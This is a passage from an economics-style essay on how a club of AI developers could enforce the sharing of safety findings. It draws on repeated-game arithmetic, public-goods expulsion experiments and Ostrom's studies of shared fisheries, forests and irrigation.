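The club must be able to tell whether A is contributing in full during the penance, which is difficult because A's offence was withholding findings that are hard to detect. If the club catches only one shortfall in four, A loses at most 0.75 on average from a single month of penance, less than the 1 it saves by withholding. A longer penance would deter the original offence, but A could also withhold during the penance, and the club would then have to add further months whenever it caught A. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) find in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* that renegotiation does not weaken punishment by many partners at all if everyone can see the breach. That condition might hold for missed deadlines, but it does not hold for hidden jailbreaks.

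A might also refuse to do penance and challenge the others to hold out. In each month of deadlock, A loses 2 and each small member loses 5.5, while a small member gains only 0.5 more by insisting on penance than by forgiving A. If refusal would mean a month with no sharing followed by normal sharing, a small member does better by insisting only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below one in twelve. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that A will accept the penance, but a large company with a reputation for stubbornness might gain by refusing.

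Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit groups of more than two, because some members may strike a deal without the rest. This is a serious problem for expulsion, because an expelled A could start a new exchange with two of the small members, which would leave A 1 ahead and each of them 4.5 ahead. Penance is less vulnerable to such deals, because no group of small members can get more than 6 each by resuming the exchange with A early.

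Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt the whole theory. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested Barrett's version on 40 students in Oslo, who played in groups of five or ten with a 10 percent chance that the game would end after each round. The theory predicts that raising the cost of contributing will increase the number of contributors, because punishers who save more by not contributing are readier to punish. In groups of five, doubling the cost should have raised the share contributing from 60 to 100 percent, but the share fell from 43 to 17 percent. Explaining the penance strategy and naming who was supposed to contribute didn't help much, as the share still fell from 54 to 16 percent. The students were equals and couldn't talk to one another, so the experiment didn't resemble a club closely, but it suggests that people don't naturally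 adopt the penance strategy even after someone explains it.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, did let players communicate. Being able to renegotiate helped them collude, contrary to some of the theory, and credible threats made before play worked best. So renegotiation may do less damage in practice than the arithmetic suggests, perhaps because players who talk after an offence can also complain about it. Neither experiment included a player the others could not do without.

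### When A's accidents hurt everyone

The example so far leaves out the risk that A, cut off from its rivals' warnings, has an accident that damages the whole industry. Let h be the expected harm to each small member from this risk during a month of punishment. If missing the warnings adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident in which each small member would lose 50, then h is 0.5.

Punishing A now gives a small member 6 − h, and forgiving it gives 5.5, so the threat remains credible only if h is below 0.5, which is a small margin. An accident that reduced a small member's payoff by 50 would cancel about nine months of its gains from the club. A loss of that size seems possible if governments reacted by halting development across the industry.

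Even the margin of 0.5 depends on the three small members ceasing to warn one another for a month. That saves them money in the example only because a small member's findings cost 2.5 and are worth just 2 to the other two. Real developers would be reluctant to do it, since that would leave them exposed to flaws their colleagues already knew about. They seem more likely to keep sharing among themselves and cut off only A. They would then get 5.5 − h by punishing and 5.5 by forgiving, so any h above zero would favour forgiveness.

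The accident would probably hurt A most, so h comes with an extra reason for A to fear exclusion. But the prospect of the accident also makes the threat of exclusion less credible. Concern for others has the same effect. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen point out that altruists can undermine a group's discipline by being unwilling to punish. People who work on AI safety may well care about what happens to A's users, and A can count on that concern.

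### Ways to make the threat credible

A club could try to avoid leaving the decision to its members. Its charter might automatically cut off access for any member who breaks a rule, and require unanimous consent to restore it. Farrell and Maskin describe work by De Marzo in which any player can insist on the original rule at any time. In some two-player games, this lets patient players sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Barrett notes that firms, unlike states, can also put lawful cooperation into a contract that courts will enforce.

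In A's case, however, every member wants the waiver, so none would use its veto or go to court to enforce a punishment it regretted. An automatic suspension is more useful if it's short, because it may be over before the members agree to lift it. A would lose 2 from one month without access, twice what it saves by withholding for a month. But the trigger has to be something nobody can dispute, such as a missed report, and A can avoid that by sending a thin report on time.

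The club might instead give the decision to someone who does not bear the loss. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen imagine a team of workers who need only report a shirker to their manager, who does the punishing. An independent panel could do the same for the club if its members' pay did not depend on A's findings. But A would probably be one of the club's main funders, and all four members would have a reason to overrule or replace the panel. They could also formally comply with its decision and keep sending A findings privately. And a panel that doesn't bear h may give it too little weight. It might cut A off even when the risk of an accident made that bad for both the members and the public.

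Fining A has an advantage over excluding it, because A can still contribute. Each member could leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it on breach. At the detection and error rates used for the equal club, the forfeit would have to be at least 1/(0.25 − 0.05), or 5, to deter A, which is two and a half months of what the club is worth to A. An honest A would lose an average of 0.25 a month to mistaken forfeits, which it could afford.

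Hirshleifer and Rasmusen warn that groups often lack the legal power to take property. A deposit paid in advance partly solves this problem, but A can refuse to pay one because the small members would rather have A without a deposit than not have A at all. If the other members received a forfeited deposit, they would profit from accusing A falsely, so the club should promise it to someone outside the club.

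Partial suspension looks better to me than any of these on the numbers, though it needs good monitoring.

Suppose urgent warnings make up a fifth of the small members' findings, in both value and cost, and everyone keeps receiving them while A does penance. A small member then gets 5.9, more than the 5.5 it would get by forgiving. A gets −0.4, 2.4 less than usual, and a δ of 0.42 is enough to deter it. If the urgent warnings are the ones that prevent accidents, most of h should disappear. Letting the offender return also gives other members less reason to hide what they know, as Ali and Miller found for temporary ostracism.

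The word "urgent" is the weak point, because members often can't tell which finding will matter until someone has exploited it, and A would press for a broad definition. If the small members gave in, A would still receive nearly everything during its punishment. A club could instead take away A's vote, which endangers nobody, but A would mind only if the club voted on things A cared about.

An outside enforcer, such as a regulator, insurer or large customer, can make a club's sanction more severe. For example, American brokers generally need to belong to a self-regulatory body to deal with the public, and nuclear insurers have put pressure on operators that their industry could not remove. If a regulator's lighter treatment of members were worth 4 a month to A, A would lose 6 a month from expulsion instead of 2. But the other members would still lose 5.5 each, so they would be no more willing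 to expel it.

The enforcer helps more if it can act while A stays in the club. The other members could report that A was not in good standing, and A would lose the 4 while the club kept exchanging findings. But the enforcer must be willing to act against A, and a government or customer that relies on A's models may find that as hard as the club does. A might also share less with members who could report it to a regulator.

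Finally, the club could try to stop depending on A by admitting a second large developer, B, whose findings are as valuable as A's. If half of what each finds duplicates what the other finds, every other member would lose 3 by expelling A, whereas each small member would lose 5.5 if B were not in the club. A would lose 5 instead of 2, because it would also miss the half of B's findings that it had not made itself. With no overlap, the others would lose 6 and A would lose 8. With complete overlap, the others would lose nothing, but A would lose only 2, the same as without B.

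A club can't create a second large developer, and if one exists (B), it will probably be A's closest competitor. Each would then lose more by disclosing than A did when its rivals were small. B might also welcome A's expulsion for commercial reasons. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note that when expelling a competitor benefits the remaining sellers, the problem is to prevent unprovoked expulsions. Or B might keep exchanging findings with A in private. At half overlap, this would bring each of them a benefit of 3 against a loss of 1, and A would regain much of what it had lost.

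## Laboratory experiments on expelling free-riders

In experiments where people play for real money and can vote to expel members of their group, they usually expel free-riders, even though in theory they should hesitate to expel anyone whose contributions they would miss. Whether they end up better off seems to depend on how much they lose with each member they expel.

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. In each period, every player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared account. Each dollar in the account pays every player the same fraction of a dollar, so the giver loses a little and the group as a whole gains. When nobody can punish anyone, players typically start by giving somewhat over half their money, then give less and less.

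### Expelling one player out of sixteen

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) put 128 Brown University undergraduates into groups of 16 for games of 15 periods. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a period, and each dollar contributed paid 0.2 to every member of the group. Each player would therefore earn 32 a period if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed. After every period the players saw what each of the others had contributed, identified by letter instead of name.

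In the version with expulsion, players could then vote to remove others. Half the votes were enough, and everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25. Expelled players spent the remaining periods in a second group, where they received 5 dollars a period and could not vote. That group never grew large enough for contributing to be profitable.

Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 percent in the first period to 31 percent in the third and 8 percent in the last. When the same players then played a game with expulsion, they began at 83 percent, before anyone had cast a vote, and reached about 98 percent by period 12. Other groups played two games with expulsion in a row, and every remaining member contributed everything from period 10 to period 13 of the second game. Average earnings were higher with expulsion, even counting the expelled players.

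The groups needed to expel few players. Those that had first played without expulsion expelled an average of 4.5 out of 16, while those that played with it twice expelled an average of 2.25 in the first game and 1.25 in the second. Groups expelled only the lowest contributor or, sometimes, the two lowest together. Failed votes also worked as warnings, because players could see how many votes each person had received, and those who received a few usually gave more in the next period.

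Standard theory predicts that players who cared only about money, and knew this about one another, would never have voted to expel anyone. Voting is free in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, but in this experiment it cost money, and so did losing the offender. In the period when the group removed them, expelled players had given just over 6 of their 10 experimental dollars on average. If an expelled player had stayed and kept giving that much, each of the others would have received about 1.2 experimental dollars a period from them. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that some players also want to punish free-riders, and that this makes the threat of expulsion credible. The sacrifice was small, though, since 1.2 experimental dollars was worth about four US cents.

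In the last period, when no expulsion vote could follow, contributions dropped sharply. The drop was much milder in earlier experiments where players could talk or where high contributors ended up in the same group. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that constant fear of expulsion kept their players from learning to trust one another.

Players often adopt such a rule themselves. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019), groups voted on whether to have one. Many chose it, even when it reduced everyone's starting money, and support grew over time. Players who voted for the rule gave more than those who voted against it, but only when the rule was in force. If developers behave similarly, a member's vote for a strict charter is weak evidence of how much they would share without one.

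### When each player matters more

Losing one player does little harm to a group of sixteen. If everyone is contributing fully, each remaining player's gain from cooperation falls by 9 percent, from 22 to 20 experimental dollars a period. The loss is larger in smaller groups.

In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005) had 96 students in Bonn play a public goods game in groups of six, with ten periods allowing expulsion and ten without it. Each token contributed returned 0.6 tokens to every member, so losing one full contributor reduced the others' gain from cooperation by 23 percent each. Three votes removed a player from a full group for the rest of the game, and the expelled player kept 10 tokens a period. The groups expelled 33 people, about a third of the players, nearly half of them in the first two periods. After the early periods,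 the remaining players contributed over 80 percent of their tokens. The average was still around 70 percent when expelled players were counted as giving nothing, whereas contributions in the game without expulsion fell towards zero. Earnings also rose, but the evidence for that is weaker (a significance level of 7 percent when comparing group averages over the whole game).

In Solda and Villeval's *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (2020), 208 people in Lyon played in groups of four. Each group began a period with a shared pot of 80 units, and each player could take up to 20 of them. Each unit left in the pot paid 0.4 to every active member, so leaving a unit cost a player 0.6 and gave each of the others 0.4. The earlier club of four equals had the same proportions, so expelling one full contributor again removes two thirds of what the others gain from cooperating. Once two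 players are out, the remaining two earn less by both leaving their units in the pot than by both taking them.

Two votes were enough to exclude a player, for one period in some groups and for three in others. An excluded player received 10 units a period. Players who could not exclude others left only 15 percent of their share in the pot, compared with 49 percent under one-period exclusion and 75 percent under three-period exclusion. The last two figures leave out periods with fewer than three active players. Average earnings hardly changed, however, because more than a fifth of the players were sitting out at any given time, a share inferred from the payoffs.

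The extreme case is a pair, where either player can end the game for both. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, had students in Nottingham play once with a stranger. Each player had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept, or 2 points to each player if given. Each player would earn 80 points if both gave everything and 60 if both gave nothing. In one version, a player who had seen the other's gift could call the game off, which left each with 61 points. This option raised average giving from 22 to 47 percent of tokens. But somebody called the game off in 76 percent of pairs, and players earned 64.6 points on average, compared with 64.5 without the option.

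| Experiment | Group size | Share of the others' gain lost with one full contributor | Giving without exclusion | Giving with exclusion | Average earnings, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 16 | 9% | 67%, falling to 8% | 83%, rising to 98% | Higher |
| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 6 | 23% | Fell towards zero | Over 80% among those remaining | Higher, on weaker evidence |
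| Solda and Villeval | 4 | 67% | 15% | 49% or 75% | No significant change |
| Nosenzo and Tufano | 2 | 95% | 22% | 47% | No significant change |

The threat of exclusion increased giving in all four experiments, even where carrying it out destroyed nearly everything, but the benefit was smaller in smaller groups. Four experiments can't establish a trend when their rules differ this much: some exclusions were permanent and others brief, and the pairs met only once. Still, there is reason to expect one, because each exclusion wastes more in a small group. A club of four developers could therefore have a credible threat and still gain little if it often had to carry the threat out.

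Nosenzo and Tufano's experiment with pairs comes closest to the problem of the indispensable member, but it leaves open the hardest part, which is how often players will punish a partner at a loss to themselves. A player who gave all 20 tokens to a partner who gave 8 would earn 56 points by staying, and would earn more by calling the game off. If the partner gave 15, the same player would earn 70 by staying and would lose 9 points by calling the game off. Small members face a similar loss when a large developer shares only part of what it finds. Players who had given more than their partner called the game off 80 percent of the time, but Nosenzo and Tufano do not report how often they lost points by doing so.

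The number of players may matter less in itself than how much each one contributes. In a working-paper version of their study, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman cite an experiment by Isaac and Walker that compared groups of 4 and 10 and found no significant effect of size on average contributions. But size matters a good deal when the group does only as well as its weakest member. *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2015) surveys past results and reports that players in such games usually sustain high effort only in groups of two or three. AI safety is somewhat like these games if one developer's accident can set back the whole industry.

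### Threats that expire

The collapse in the last period of Cinyabuguma and colleagues' games suggests that a threat works only while people can still carry it out. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* tested this more directly by letting players expel one another only once, after round 5 of 15. Efficiency was about 58 percent, and about 57 percent in a version where players also voted on punishments after round 10. The punishment vote increased contributions beforehand, but its costs offset the gain. The paper concludes that expulsion may not help a group unless it is possible in every period.

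Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues found much the same with a different game. Six workers each chose an effort level, and the lowest effort determined the team's output. A manager, who shared in the output but did no work, could pay to replace up to three workers with people waiting outside. Some managers could do this in every round, others never, and others only during a worker's first five rounds. Effort above 7 was wasted. In the second half of the game, workers who could lose their jobs at any time averaged an effort of 7.0, compared with 3.0 for workers with permanent jobs.

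The probation system did little better than permanent jobs, with an average of 3.7. Workers who passed probation cut their effort by 1.1 units in the next round, and their teammates then cut theirs a little too. A safety club would risk a similar drop in effort if its charter gave founding members permanent seats, or if it examined new members closely and old ones hardly at all.

Some teams had imperfect monitoring, meaning the manager saw only a worker's productivity, which matched effort half the time and could be up to two units off. The threat of firing still worked, and effort averaged 7.2 when managers could always fire. Managers allowed for bad luck by tolerating lower output, but they also kept firing longer. They fired someone in 32 percent of rounds, compared with 21 percent when they could see effort exactly, and some of the workers they fired had only been unlucky.

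This is encouraging for a club that has only rough evidence about its members, but two features of the experiment made the managers' job easier. The noise was small enough that a worker who did almost nothing could never look diligent, whereas a developer that hides its findings can. Managers could also replace a fired worker by paying a fee, so the place never stayed empty.

A club might also want expulsion to be automatic, so that members can't decide against it when a case arises. In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) automatically excluded the lowest contributor in three kinds of team. Solda and Villeval report that efficiency rose dramatically, though by less in teams that depended on their weakest member. Such a rule might not expel a large developer that withholds half its findings, because the other half may still be more than any other member shares.

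### Warnings and readmission

Warnings seem useful when they add to an existing threat of expulsion, and less useful when they must come before anyone can be expelled. In *Two strikes and you are out!*, Levy (2019) compared groups of six Australian students that could expel members immediately with groups that had to issue a formal strike first. Players who received a strike gave more afterwards (7.33 out of 10 instead of 6.25), but overall contributions were higher in the groups that could expel without warning. Levy argues that players with a clean record gave less because they could not yet be expelled.

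The two-strike rule did not save many members either. Groups with the rule had 4.6 players left on average and groups without it had 5.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a player who received a few votes knew that the next vote could expel them. The comparison suggests that clubs should be allowed, but not required, to warn first-time offenders. However, Levy had only 17 groups, and a free first offence takes up a larger share of a ten-period game than of a club's lifetime.

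Groups that can choose the severity of a penalty tend to match it to the offense. Solda and Villeval let some groups vote on the length of an exclusion, from one period to three. The groups chose longer exclusions for players who had taken much more than the others or who kept offending. Exclusions averaged about two periods. Players in these groups left 64 percent of their share in the pot, which is between the figures for fixed one-period and three-period exclusions. Both differences could be due to chance.

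Every excluded player in this experiment returned to the same group, so the results also show how players behave after readmission. When the rules fixed the length of exclusion, players who had been out for three periods behaved better on their return than those who had been out for one. When the group chose the length, this advantage was smaller, and players excluded for three periods were more inclined to retaliate by voting to exclude others. Solda and Villeval suggest that people judge the intention behind a penalty as well as its size, so when the group can choose, players see the longer exclusion as hostile and the shorter one as forgiving.

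This is an argument for a safety club to set the length of long suspensions in its charter, before anyone has offended. If the members prefer to decide case by case, short suspensions look safer, because a developer that resents a long one could return and withhold information more carefully than before. Players in Solda and Villeval's experiment could not retaliate this way, since everyone could see what they took.

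Kopányi-Peuker and colleagues also followed workers who were fired and later rehired. When managers could fire at any time, these workers' effort relative to their team rose from 0.74 before they were fired to 0.98 after they were rehired. With noisy monitoring, it rose from 0.79 to 0.96. Ali and Miller argue for letting offenders return because of what other members will report, but these results suggest that offenders often improve too, as long as they can be fired again.

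### Contributions made under threat

People who give because they fear expulsion reveal little about what they would do without that threat. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014), in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, tested this with 150 people in Jena, who played a two-stage game up to 15 times with changing partners. In the first stage, three members of a group of five could each contribute up to 4 units. The other two members then voted on whether to exclude one of the three. In the second stage, everyone still in the group could contribute up to 10 units, and nobody could exclude anyone afterwards.

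Half the participants saw what each person had given in the first stage and could pick out a low contributor to exclude. The rest saw only the amounts, so they could exclude only a random person. Those who had to contribute under their own player number gave slightly more in the first stage (an average of 2.42 compared with 2.14) but much less in the second (2.89 compared with 4.34).

First-stage gifts explained about 31 percent of the variation in second-stage gifts when they were anonymous, but only about 3 percent when voters could target the giver. Other players also predicted gifts better in the anonymous groups. In the later rounds, the correlation between their guesses about what someone would give next and the actual gifts was 0.52 in those groups and 0.10 in the others. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein argue that many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and that anonymous gifts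 gave them better grounds for expecting it. The difference in second-stage giving is large, but it comes from only five sessions, and a test that treats each session as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.08.

The motive for contributing matters more for information than for money. A token is worth the same to the group whether its owner gave it gladly or out of fear, but a member that shares safety findings only to stay in the club has a reason to leave out useful details and send just enough to avoid expulsion. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein's participants could see roughly how much they had to give to avoid exclusion. Someone who gave nothing under their own number faced a 72 percent chance of exclusion, compared with 13 percent for someone who gave 2 units. Giving the full 4 only lowered the chance to 5 percent, and the typical player gave 2.

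A club also needs to know which members it can rely on when its sanctions are useless, for example during a fast-moving attack or near the end of a race between developers. Years of punctual reports under threat of suspension would be a poor guide to that. The club might learn more by leaving some kinds of report voluntary, or by collecting them through an intermediary that removes the sender's name, but it could then no longer punish anyone for not sending them. In the experiment this had little effect, since first-stage giving was only about 12 percent lower when it was anonymous, but the participants were strangers with no commercial secrets to protect.

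### How far the results carry over to AI developers

The players in these games started with equal means, so voters could easily identify free-riders by their low contributions. This doesn't work when one developer is dominant. In the earlier example of a club with one large member, A could withhold half its findings and still give three times as much as anyone else. The others would have to judge A by what it could have given, which they cannot see, and they might feel more grateful than cheated.

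Seeing contributions also made the punishments fair, because players in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' groups almost never had to wonder whether they were expelling the right person. Anger at free-riders seems to have made the threat of expulsion credible, and that anger may be weaker when players only suspect an offence.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants in that experiment earned about 25 dollars for a session of an hour and a half, and those who voted to expel somebody gave up only a few cents a period, which made it easy to act on principle. The people who decide for an AI company would be giving up warnings that protect their customers, and they would have to justify this to colleagues and shareholders. They might still vote to expel a member out of anger or for the pleasure of seeing a competitor lose something, but an experiment with students can't show whether those motives would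 outweigh the losses.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that players in several of these experiments, including those of Cinyabuguma and colleagues and of Nosenzo and Tufano, could not talk to one another before they voted or left. They could not agree to forgive a free-rider, as the small members of A's club could, so their readiness to punish is weak evidence that such a club would expel A.

These games also had no one player whose removal would end cooperation among the rest. In Nosenzo and Tufano's pairs, both players were indispensable and each received 61 points if either left, whereas each small member would lose more than A would if A were expelled. A closer test would give one of four players most of the resources, hide how much each player had received, and let the others talk before they voted.

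## Field studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation

Unlike many of the laboratory players, villagers who share a canal or a forest can talk before they punish anyone, and they go on living beside the offender afterwards. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, whose users had made and enforced their own rules for at least a century. One of the systems was more than 1,000 years old.

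Ostrom spent weeks looking for specific rules that such groups had in common, as she recalls in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009). The rules varied too much from place to place, so she settled on eight more general features, which she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they put in.
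3. Most people who have to follow the rules can help change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups belong to bigger ones that handle their common business.

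A shared resource needs boundaries first, because people will not hold back if strangers can take whatever they leave. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an outsider who bought land gained no right to the common pasture. Villagers could also ruin the pasture themselves, so from 1517 no villager could send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. An official counted the cows and kept half of any fine.

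### Who watched and what a first offence cost

Near Valencia, farmers along a canal take water in turn. Each may use as much as he needs before the next man opens his gate. Anyone who isn't ready misses his turn, so the next farmer tends the fields near the canal, where he can see what the man ahead of him is doing. Ostrom points out that monitoring therefore takes almost no extra effort. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canal. An elected official supervises the patrols and can lose his job if he allocates water unfairly.

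Records of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and the accuser received a third of the fine. The rules allowed heavy fines, but the actual ones were a few pennies at most, although stolen water could save a season's crop. Even so, the books record only about 200 thefts, while Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators had some 25,000 chances a year to steal water. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, irrigators would still have taken only about 3 percent of those chances.

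The cost of the fines, a few pennies each, can't explain this alone. Ostrom argues that most farmers were willing to follow the rules as long as they believed others did too. A farmer caught stealing lost some of his good name and learned that the guards would probably catch anyone else who tried it. In the chapter in Ingram and Hong, she describes the first sanction as information more than deterrence. A heavy fine might have made an enemy of someone who had broken the rules once in a desperate week. About two thirds of the people fined in Castellón in a given year do not appear in the book again, which fits this account, though the guards may have missed their later offences.

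The Japanese villages had a longer series of penalties. They closed the common mountain land except on set days, so anyone found there at other times was obviously breaking a rule. Most hired "detectives", who patrolled every day on horseback in pairs. A detective could deal with an occasional offender quietly by demanding cash and sake, which he kept. The offender also lost the illegal harvest, and had to pay the village a fine to get his tools and horse back. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily the offender made amends. Villages occasionally used the final penalties, complete ostracism and then banishment.

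In the village of Hirano, a detective found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They thought that the headman had set the opening day too late and that their vegetables would die without the poles. The village fined them, but had them give money to the local school instead of the usual sake. This punished the offence without risking a break with some of the village's most prominent families.

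Villages also adjusted enforcement in hard times. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one village was taking wood illegally, and the inspectors kept quiet because they thought the trouble would pass. Another village, Shiwa, watched more closely during a severe drought, when a single theft of water could do great harm. Even the guards were tempted to break the dikes, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

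### What the successes and failures had in common

Ostrom picked these cases because they had lasted, so a broader sample is needed to show whether the principles distinguish success from failure. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases from them. Each case was coded for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. A case supports a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. The ratio in the last column below is the number of supportive cases divided by the number of unsupportive ones.

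| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supportive cases per unsupportive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| Monitors accountable to users, or users themselves | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |

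If graduated sanctions had nothing to do with success, their ratio would be about 1. The equivalent figure for accountable monitors is about 1.7, because most of the cases with information on them were successes. Both actual ratios are higher than these, and the one for accountable monitors is much higher. Who monitors answer to matters more than whether there are any. In one forest in Nepal, local users hired the guards, paid them and checked their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to cut too much timber.

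The numbers are small, however. If Cox and colleagues had misjudged two of the cases that support accountable monitors, the ratio would fall from 11.7 to 6.6. Fewer than half of the 77 cases had usable information on graduated sanctions. A case without graduated sanctions might have had harsh penalties or none, so the figures can't show that mild first penalties work better than severe ones. Written rules also may not reflect practice. Of three Indian communities with graduated penalties for misusing their forests, only the successful one applied them strictly.

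The bigger problem is that these are correlations. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The villages had hired guards, and fined people more often, because their forests were already in a bad state. Elsewhere the bias could run the other way, if people who get on well find it easier both to protect a forest and to agree on penalties. A safety information club might likewise adopt detailed sanctions because its members were already withholding information, or because they trusted one another and never expected to use them, and counting the charters that contain sanctions would not show which.

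Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the cases to find which combinations of principles work. They split Ostrom's eight principles into eleven, as Cox and colleagues had done. Successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven and unsuccessful ones 4.3, and no single principle was enough. Rules that suited local conditions and rules that shared costs and benefits fairly seemed to matter everywhere. When a community had both, graduated sanctions further improved its odds of success.

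This suggests that a club can't expect much from copying graduated sanctions into an otherwise unfair agreement. But the evidence for particular combinations is limited, since only 27 cases had complete information. Graduated sanctions were among the hardest to assess, with no usable information for 12 of the 20 fisheries. Baggio and colleagues also counted a case as successful only if its users had no problems with conflict or trust, so part of the link between fairness and success may come from that definition of success.

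### Whether strong ties make sanctions unnecessary

Some critics think Ostrom's principles give formal rules too much credit. Cox and colleagues quote Cleaver's account of water management in western Zimbabwe, where people preferred to spend time reaching agreement rather than set up and impose penalties. They also shared labour and belonged to the same churches and savings clubs. The village that seemed best at managing its water also cooperated well in other ways. Singleton and Taylor similarly argue that Ostrom's own cases succeeded because each was a community of "mutually vulnerable actors". On this view, the principles are a result of strong communities, and a group without such ties would gain little by adopting them.

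Ostrom had already argued in 1990 that users could have avoided the expense of guards and penalties if reputation and shared norms had been enough. All the long-lived groups she studied paid for both. Shared norms can also make conflict worse. In medieval Valencia, a sense of honour probably made farmers more willing to fight over water. Cox and colleagues agree that Ostrom's design principles leave out important social conditions, but find that most of the criticism is theoretical. On a five-point scale of support for the principles, nine abstract works averaged 2.3 and 46 detailed field studies averaged 3.9.

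As critics point out, much of the compliance that small fines appear to produce probably comes from social ties. A farmer who needs his neighbours' help at harvest has more to fear from their disapproval than from a fine of a few pennies. But this is a poor reason for AI developers to do without sanctions, because they are competitors with few obligations to one another outside the club. A confidential warning that only four or five rivals hear about would do little damage to an offender's reputation. Developers would probably need heavier penalties than villagers do, or outside customers and regulators who cared about a member's standing.

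### Applying the principles to a safety information club

A club can easily keep a list of the firms that receive its findings, but it is harder to stop those findings from reaching outsiders. Baggio and colleagues found that clear rules about who may use a resource mattered most when the resource moved around, as tuna do. Safety findings move even more easily, since a member can pass one to an outsider in a single message. The club also has to specify which findings members must share. If it requires them to share "significant vulnerabilities" without defining the term, a member can decide that an awkward one isn't significant.

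Proportionality is harder to apply, because members can measure it in two ways. In the earlier club with one large developer, A, and three small ones, A supplies two thirds of the total value of the findings and receives only 11 percent, but it also bears only 12 percent of the burden of disclosure. A could complain that it gives far more than it gets, while the small members could reply that its share of the benefit is close to its share of the burden. An irrigation group can send more water to members who do more work. The club has no extra findings to give A, so it would have to offer lower fees or more votes, and extra votes would make A harder to punish.

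Letting members write the rules should be simple in a small club, but the rules may suit the strongest members. In the chapter in Ingram and Hong, Ostrom warns that a local elite that makes most of the decisions will mainly look after itself. A club that needed A's signature might let A decide what counts as a breach.

Monitoring transfers least well to safety information clubs, because a developer can't see a finding that a rival has kept to itself. A Valencian farmer can see when his neighbour's gate is open, and even the large joint tasks in Ostrom's cases were easy to watch. In the Philippines, nine irrigation groups rebuilt a dam of bamboo, sand and rock whenever the river destroyed it. They divided it into sections, so each team could see the others' progress. Attendance at the compulsory work was about 94 percent.

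A club could still adapt the approach of the Japanese villages, which closed the mountain so that merely being there was an offence. It might require every member to sign a monthly statement that it had shared everything the charter covers. A dishonest member could sign anyway, but if an employee or a court case later revealed the hidden finding, the member could no longer claim that it had forgotten to report it. The statement would also make some employees more reluctant to go along with withholding findings, because somebody would have to sign it.

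Communities monitor the resource as well as one another, and Cox and colleagues think these should be two separate principles. A club could do something similar by tracking the flaws that outside researchers and attackers find in its members' models. If many of these were new to the club, members would know they were either missing a lot or hiding a lot. They could therefore tell whether the exchange was working, though not which firm was to blame.

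The strong result for accountable monitors may not apply to small clubs. In a village, the guards answer to many users who have roughly equal stakes. The staff of a small club would answer to five or six firms, one of which might pay much of the budget and also be the most likely suspect. Castellón gave accusers a share of the fine, which suited an offence that other people could see. In a club, this would encourage false accusations, as would paying forfeited deposits to the other members.

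Mild first penalties also depend on monitoring. A fine of a few pennies could reassure honest farmers because they knew the guards caught somebody almost every day. If a safety club issued its first warning for a finding that a member had hidden a year earlier, the other members would learn mainly that withholding can go unnoticed for a year. The warning might still be worth giving to a firm that had misunderstood the rules, but it would do little to convince the other members that everyone else was complying.

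#### Expulsion and exit

Expelling a fisherman leaves more for everyone else, unlike expelling a developer. Suppose ten boats share a catch of 100 tonnes a year, the most the stock can sustain. If they expel one boat, each of the others can catch 11.1 tonnes instead of 10. Fishermen therefore have a reason to be too harsh, whereas developers have a reason to be too lenient.

The Philippine irrigation groups are a closer match, because they need their members' labour. Their by-laws usually allow them to suspend or expel a member who breaks the rules and to confiscate his land. Each working member owes about 39 days of labour a year, which the group would lose by expelling him, but many landless people in the area want a plot. The group can therefore give his land, and the work that goes with it, to someone else. An AI club has no firms waiting to join that could replace a leading developer.

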